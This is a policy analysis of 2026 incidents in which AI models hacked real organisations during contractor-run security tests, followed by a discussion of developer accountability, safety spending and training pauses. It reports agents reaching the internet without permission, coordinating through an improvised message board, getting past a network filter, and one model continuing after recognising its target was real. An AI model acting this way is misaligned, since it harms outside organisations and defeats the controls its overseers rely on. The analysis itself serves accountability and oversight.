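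The fault came to light because two developers did work that helped the others. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the separate break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six runs that had reached three organisations and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told the other developers in the last days of July.

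Such a fault is easy to miss. Someone reading 1,000 of Anthropic's runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Checking beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far more reliable. Anthropic accepts that better checks on either side could have prevented the incidents.

The companies described the fault in different ways. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic's instructions to Claude said there was no internet access, but Irregular's machines had it, and neither company knew. Anthropic said it would fix the problem "as if the responsibility were ours alone". On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment, but promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. *Meta AI model hacks another company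 during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

Google made no announcement until September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about the incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had told the three affected companies but saw no need to tell the public, because its model had done no damage. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Google had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Google had learned of the fault after other companies' disclosures and said nothing publicly for about seven weeks.

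In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular blamed "human oversight" for giving a fictional target the same name as a real website. It described the internet access as unintentional, which suggests a mistake in its own system. But it also plans to document each test's setup with its clients to prevent "future misunderstandings". If the problem was a misunderstanding, Irregular and its client may each have done their part as intended, with nobody assigned to check that the parts matched.

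Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident, and that Irregular had not named anyone as responsible for the fixes (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular had earlier declined to say whether the fault affected any clients besides the three then known (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later.

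*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair as a failure to manage a supplier more than a sign of what the models can do. This is right about the open connection, but a contractor isn't responsible for how a model behaves once it is online. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic trained both, so it is responsible for that difference. It has since hired METR to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff, which should give a more independent account than either company's own.

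### Why it matters who gets the blame

Who is liable for an accident affects who has a reason to prevent it. Irregular has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. If courts held only a contractor of that size liable for a test, victims of an accident that did $10 billion of damage could recover less than a twentieth of what they were owed. Developers would also have a reason to send their riskiest tests to small companies. If courts held the developer liable as well, it would have a reason to check the contractor's work.

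Developers can also make a contractor's job harder. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. A developer that sets such a deadline has some responsibility for what the contractor doesn't have time to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept Irregular as a partner. This may reflect confidence in its repairs, but they may not have had much choice, because few other companies do such specialised work.

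Responsibility can also be unclear between a developer and the businesses that use its models. Under Anthropic's new data-retention arrangement, for example, only the customer can look into an alert. If the customer ignored one and somebody got hurt, Anthropic could say that the customer had received the warning. The customer could reply that the model should have refused to help. Both might be partly right, and the victim would still have to prove a case against one of them. A contract that says who must act on an alert, and how quickly, would leave less room for that dispute.

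### Many hands inside one company

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the result, because each did only a small part and may not have known about the rest. In an AI company, one team trains a model, another tests it, a third builds the computer systems and an executive approves the release. All of them could do a reasonable job by their own standards, and the company could still release something dangerous.

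OpenAI had a partial warning weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May 2026, according to the company's account, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and, in some cases, reaching the internet without permission. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed. But OpenAI wrote that the people involved didn't yet understand what the message board meant for controlling the models, and that the leaders who handled the response in July didn't know how significant it was.

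Unclear responsibility can also reduce effort before anything goes wrong. If ten people share the value of their team's work equally, someone whose extra hour produces $100 earns only $10 for it, so people stop working too early. Each person would need to receive the whole $100 to have the right incentive, which is impossible if the shares can't add up to more than the team produces. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no way of dividing exactly what the team produces solves this problem when nobody can tell who contributed what.

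Suppose the developer in the basic example has ten teams. Each bears the full burden of its own safety work, such as missed deadlines, but only a tenth of the company's loss from a disaster. If the teams decided for themselves, their total safety effort would fall from $611 million to about $279 million. That would be too little even for the company's own interests, without counting harm to anyone else.

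Holmström's remedy is to base payments on the team's result without requiring them to add up to the value of what the team produced. For example, a company could cancel everyone's bonus after a serious accident. This would give each team a much stronger reason to care about the result, but also give everyone a reason to hide accidents. Managers can do better if they can see who did what, which is why giving a task to a named person helps.

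### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. It broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and moved the work into its other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

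In February 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to its staff and the public. It moved the members to other jobs and called the change a routine reorganisation. The closure is weaker evidence about safety effort because the team's main job wasn't to test models or build safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness team is a more important case. It assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company reportedly described this as "streamlining" before a share sale, at a time when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted staff to focus on the core business.

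OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together.

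Critics also point out that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, and OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had recently left, which added to worries that the company was putting growth ahead of safety. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over Heidecke's role. Someone in that position can change a model's design early, but also has to choose between safety and a research deadline, perhaps without anyone else knowing about the conflict.

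### When spreading the work helps

There is a reasonable case for placing safety experts among the people who build models. A biologist who works with the training team may notice a problem months before a central team would see the finished model. Several people looking for problems can also find more of them than one team can.

Suppose OpenAI has a central team that misses 10% of serious problems, and replaces it with three experts who each miss 30%. If all three examine every problem and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2.7%. But if each examines only a random half of the problems, trusting the others to cover the rest, they miss about 27%, even though the organisation chart is the same.

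To tell which has happened, an outsider would need to know what the experts do and what power they have. One sign of wider ownership is a named person who must approve each release and can refuse. A head of safety could fill that role, but having everyone report to her doesn't show that she can stop a launch. If a product manager with a deadline sets the experts' pay and priorities, their safety work will probably shrink over time, even if nobody decides to cut it.

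Dangers that span several subjects are a harder test of OpenAI's arrangement. The Hugging Face break-in involved coordination among agents as well as hacking skill, and a cybersecurity expert could reasonably treat the coordination as someone else's subject. OpenAI could show that its arrangement works by naming who is responsible for such cases and measuring how long a warning takes to get from the person who first notices the danger to someone who can stop the work.

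## What developers spend on safety

Two companies could organise their safety staff in the same way but give them very different amounts of money and compute. These amounts are hard to find out. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for safety research, and the numbers that developers publish cover only parts of their safety effort.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

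Anthropic's measurement covers only one week in July, and safety's share of compute can fall even when safety research uses as much as before. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a large training run that uses another 50. Safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, although safety researchers still use 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, which should show whether the July week was typical.

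News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Indian Express reports that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the sample week to 13–20 July, reports instead that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". This describes a share of research compute as a share of all compute, and safety work in general as monitoring. The 6% figure is safer to cite, as long as it is described as a share of research compute.

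### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in July 2023.

OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 for safety work, spread over four years. If its total compute tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

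OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even this promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the promised fifth of compute. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". These accounts come from insiders, some of whom had left unhappy, but the accounts agree with one another. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute the team used.

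Headcounts are another way to measure effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate covered only that group, and OpenAI also had staff working on misuse and other kinds of safety. In the same month, Google DeepMind's main team for the long-term safety of AI wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled, but without its starting size or the growth of the rest of the company, it is unclear whether safety's share of the staff rose or fell.

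| Developer | Figure | What it measures | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 6% | Safety's share of AI research compute | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 20%, promised | Share of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | July 2023 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | about 20% | Monitoring cost as a share of the inference monitored | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | from about 30 people to about 16 | Staff working on the safety of human-level AI | August 2024 | A former employee |
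| Google DeepMind | up 39%, then 37% | Growth of one safety team | 2023 and part of 2024 | The team |

No two rows measure the same thing, so the table can't show which company makes the most effort. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, for example, isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6% for research. Anthropic also screens its AI agents' actions before they are carried out, and this screening blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. It is unclear how much of the compute for screening is included in the 6%.

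### From shares to dollars

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated three developers' total spending in 2025, which makes it easier to judge the fraction spent on safety. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are partly speculative. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

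| Company and period | Total | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | counted with staff |
| MiniMax, first nine months | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai, first six months | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million |

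There is no separate category for safety. If Anthropic had devoted 6% of its R&D compute to safety in 2025, that would have cost about $246 million, or 2.5% of its total spending. This estimate is rough, because the 6% comes from a single week in 2026 and Epoch's category may not match Anthropic's definition of research compute. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly. If its $8.95 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was split between research and inference as in 2025, 6% of the research part would be about $320 million in six months.

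The estimate also excludes spending on safety staff. If 5% of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs went to safety, the 2025 total would rise to $391 million, or 4% of Anthropic's spending. If 20% did, the total would be $826 million, or 8.5%. Staff spending, which is unknown, could therefore add more to the total than the known spending on compute.

Comparing shares can also be misleading because developers' R&D compute budgets differ so much in size. At the rates in the table, MiniMax would have spent about $189 million on R&D compute in a full year. Even if it had used all of this for safety, it would have spent less than Anthropic's estimated $246 million. Z.ai would have had to use about two-thirds of its R&D compute for safety to match Anthropic.

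A larger company can spend more on safety than a smaller one and still not do enough, because its models may be more dangerous and some safety work, such as monitoring, has to grow with the number of users. But designing a test for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so for that kind of work the amount spent on safety matters more than its share of the company's spending.

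Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. If a company doubled its R&D compute from $4.1 billion to $8.2 billion while safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, its spending on safety compute would rise from $246 million to $328 million. A critic who said that safety's share had fallen by a third would be right, and so would the company if it said that its safety spending had risen by a third.

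Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of the total computing capacity used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Outsiders could use totals like these to calculate how much compute a developer uses for safety, but only if the developer discloses what share of its compute goes to safety.

### One budget, many answers

A company can also change its safety share without reallocating any compute, by changing what it counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish a breakdown of their compute, and give an invented example. In it, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, and 4% to running classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse. Customers use 21%, including 2% whose results feed back into training,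 and 7% sits idle.

The table shows how much of this one budget counts as safety spending under several definitions. It counts all research that doesn't improve capabilities as safety research, which may be too broad.

| What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
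| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All research compute plus the classifiers | 11.1% |
| Safety research and a quarter of capability research | All research compute | 29.4% |

The last row has some basis. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to customers and can also make it safer. The same is true of work that reduces made-up answers or makes AI agents less likely to delete files they should have kept. A company could count a quarter of its capability research as safety work on these grounds without fabricating anything, though it might be stretching the term.

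Projects that serve both safety and capability are the hardest to classify. Suppose a project uses ten units of compute and is 70% about safety and 30% about capability. Dean and Larsen would count none of the ten units as safety, because they classify any compute that improves capabilities as capability work. Anthropic would presumably count all ten as safety, because its reported rule moves a project to capability when the two benefits are equal. Splitting the compute in proportion to the benefits would count seven units as safety.

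Dean and Larsen chose a strict rule because they want to limit capability research, and a company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel that research as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) have the same goal in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count harmless work as capability work than leave capability work outside the limit, and they say their definition isn't meant to measure exactly what improves capabilities. The simplest rule they consider would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Definitions like these may help slow AI development, but they are likely to understate how much safety work a company does.

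The numbers are also hard to check. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, auditing would be accurate enough to show that capability research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but nearly useless for checking a safety share of 4%, which is smaller than the error.

Compute also undercounts work that needs few chips. A security engineer fixing a network vulnerability, or a biologist writing questions to test a model, may use almost none. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of metrics, including how researchers divide their time. Staff time is also an imperfect measure, because AI agents now do much of the work and one researcher might supervise fifty of them. But compute and staff time together would be harder to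 misread than either alone.

### Restrictions that no budget shows

A safety budget leaves out the cost of a delay and most of the cost of restricting a risky model. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems on 7 August 2026, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

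These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who saw only the total would hardly notice that OpenAI had cut work on its most advanced model by more than half. That cut could have been expensive if it delayed the release.

The same numbers can also make a restriction look more protective than it was. The company moved most of the chips it took off Astra to other models, and the figures don't show how much of that computing went to safety work. The restriction probably reduced the risk if those models were much less dangerous, but it may have added little safety if the company used the chips to improve another model that would soon be as capable as Astra.

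### Counting publications

Outsiders without access to a company's accounts can still count its publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title alone the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each publication as safety or not and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

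OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation for caring more about safety. But the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts covered ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post in an average year would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points.

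A more serious problem is that companies choose what to publish. A commenter on the forum version of Finke's post objected that the leading labs keep most of their research on improving language models secret, so outsiders can't tell from published work what fraction of the labs' research concerns safety. Finke had expected the labs to publish successful results after about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely share research that would help improve the best models.

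A hypothetical example shows how much publication counts could misstate the share of a lab's work that is on safety. A lab does 100 projects in a year, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 8 of the capability projects, so 65% of its publications are about safety, compared with 20% of its projects. The next year it does the same work but publishes 16 more capability projects, perhaps because customers want to read about its coding tools. Safety falls to 38% of its publications, and the lab appears much less committed to safety even though its work hasn't changed.

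Finke suggests that Anthropic's share may have declined partly because the staff who build products such as Claude Code have become more vocal. Another commenter pointed out that the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear. DeepMind's share is probably too low because the company publishes a great deal of scientific research that has little to do with frontier language models. Finke also reports that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources and permission to publish, which would lower the published share further.

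Companies keep some capability research secret, which raises safety's share of their published research. The count also leaves out some safety posts and includes unrelated science, which lowers that share. Nobody knows which effect is larger at each company. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much safety work a company does and somewhat better evidence of what it wants the public to see. Finke accepts much of this criticism, and considers the count accurate but doubts that it reflects how much safety work companies do.

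### Grades for safety practices

Finke thinks the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is a much better comparison. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For each edition, a panel of independent experts grades the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

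In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than people.

The index covers more companies than the spending figures do, but it doesn't measure spending. A company could improve its grade cheaply by publishing its whistleblowing policy, but would get little credit for an expensive security project it kept secret. The grades also depend on the experts' judgement and on how much each company discloses, so some of the gap between American and Chinese developers might come from differences in disclosure rather than in safety work.

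A company can rank above its competitors on safety and still do too little if the whole field is weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but thinks it is still inadequate.

### Percentages that are hard to trace

Reliable figures are scarce, so rough estimates can easily be mistaken for facts. The web page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts Anthropic's spending on "Safety & Alignment" at 5–8% of its costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, and its competitors' at 1–3%. These numbers could be roughly right. If Anthropic spent the estimated $246 million on safety compute in 2025, a total of 5–8% would mean that about 8% to 18% of its staff and other costs also went to safety, which is quite possible.

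The fact that the estimate is possible is weak evidence for it, since 4% and 10% are possible too. Its categories are also unclear. It lists safety separately from compute and "talent", although safety work consists mostly of people and compute. A safety researcher's salary could count as either safety or "talent", and nobody could check the total without knowing which. The figure for competitors is even harder to assess because it is a single range for companies that may differ greatly.

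Anthropic's 6% can't be used to confirm the estimate of 5–8%, even though it lies inside that range. It is a share of research compute in one week, while the estimate is a share of everything the company spends in a year. If research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2026, as it did in 2025, then 6% of research compute would be only about 3.6% of all compute.

A safety percentage is hard to interpret without knowing who measured it, in what period, what counted as safety and what the total included. For example, "Anthropic spends 6% on safety" could mean about $246 million a year if the total is R&D compute in 2025, or about $582 million if the total is all of the company's spending.

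## Decisions to cut, keep or raise safety effort

Decisions to shorten a test, drop a promise or hold back a model help show what a company does when safety and speed conflict, which spending figures rarely do. Most of these decisions have a date, a stated reason and some visible downside, so they offer a rough test of the explanations for under-investment.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

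OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could justify part of the cut. Suppose testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. They then have a 97% chance of finding it in 180 days, but only a 13% chance in seven. To do as well in a week, automated tests would have to do about 26 times as much useful searching per day. That is plausible for tests a program can grade, but much less so when an expert has to invent an attack nobody has tried.

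If the newspaper's sources were right, competition is the best explanation for this cut. In the same month, OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The change shows that OpenAI expected its rivals' behaviour to affect its standards, though it doesn't prove that competition shortened the tests.

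### The pledge Anthropic dropped

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its rivals raced ahead.

This company policy applies the replacement argument. It also closely matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough.

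The change cost Anthropic no money, but Anthropic gave up a way of influencing its rivals, who have more reason to slow down when a competitor has firmly committed to doing so. Defenders of flexible policies argue that the technology changes so fast that a rigid promise can force a company to do things that no longer help safety. Critics worry that vaguer policies make it easier for managers to rationalize what they already wanted to do. Both concerns are reasonable. A company can also drop a promise without reducing its safety effort, and Anthropic delayed several models later that year.

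### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says the company feared starting an arms race and lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. Once ChatGPT came out, Anthropic decided that the race had begun anyway and that it could release its own model. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. His account suggests that Anthropic showed real restraint, but only until a rival released its model.

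Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as later writing that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI gave investors a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a company short of chips gives up less by waiting, so both explanations could be partly true.

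On 5 June, Anthropic called on the leading developers to slow down together, but did not pause on its own. Four days later it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, The Next Web reported. So Anthropic did not choose all of the limits on its models that year.

### Pauses after the summer incidents

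On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and also put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Altman said that safety standards needed time to catch up, according to the blog post *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026).

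Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that AI company employees published in July, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The letter and the disclosure of the break-in came in the same month, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

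Anthropic at first argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had slowed some work after its own models' break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its test systems. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

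OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web pointed out that, on the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

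OpenAI paused again later in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

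News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to KTVU, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is good evidence that an unwelcome test result can stop a release, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers wouldn't want one that exceeds its instructions. A month later, thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI may have lost one version of its product but kept its place in the market.

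Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the delay supported his case for leaving such decisions to companies. The delay may still have been a sincere precaution, since a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test.

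### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

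This was separate from the release restrictions Amodei announced, though some news reports called it a six-week release delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

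Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the earlier group will stay in this work indefinitely. The second group is only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but it includes several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, so the transfers could slow capability research by more than 2%.

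Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said other companies were finding problems on a similar scale now that AI could search for them. The count doesn't measure how serious the problems were, but it suggests that security work has become much more productive. In the basic model, that can justify doing more of it even if a company cares no more about safety than before.

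Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model contribute to research on more capable successors. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### What the delay buys

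Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says the 14-day wait matters more, provided that Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of AI research.

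| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that dangerous AI might be six generations of Claude away. Six waits would delay it by at most 84 days, and by less if older models keep doing useful research during each wait.

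METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company stopped all research for six weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before.

Lifland's estimates measure only time, but for Anthropic, the work done during the delay may matter more than the delay itself. For example, securing a model's weights before the model exists could prevent theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

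### Did Anthropic slow down alone?

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that pacing the frontier was "not something they will do on their own". This matches Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic was committing by itself only to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that limits on the speed of progress would need coordination between companies and then between countries.

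The November announcement seems to contradict Mowshowitz, but Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus, on 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and its other intellectual property. This was almost certainly the delay announced in November, so the prospectus Mowshowitz relied on already contained the main evidence against his conclusion.

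His reading is still mostly right about large sacrifices. Anthropic postponed one run without requiring its rivals to match it, and adopted a waiting period at most a quarter as long as the one it recommends for everyone. As Tech Trenches points out, it also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic may not have been acting alone, either. By the time it filed the prospectus, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model. These decisions fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two companies can each hold a slower pace as long as the other does. If a rival released a much stronger model before January and Anthropic then extended its delay because its safeguards weren't ready, that would be far better evidence that it will slow down alone.

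### "Not due to any safety or security incidents"

Amodei said that no incident at Anthropic, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That may be true of the immediate cause, but in September he had named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two things that convinced him the industry had to slow down. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

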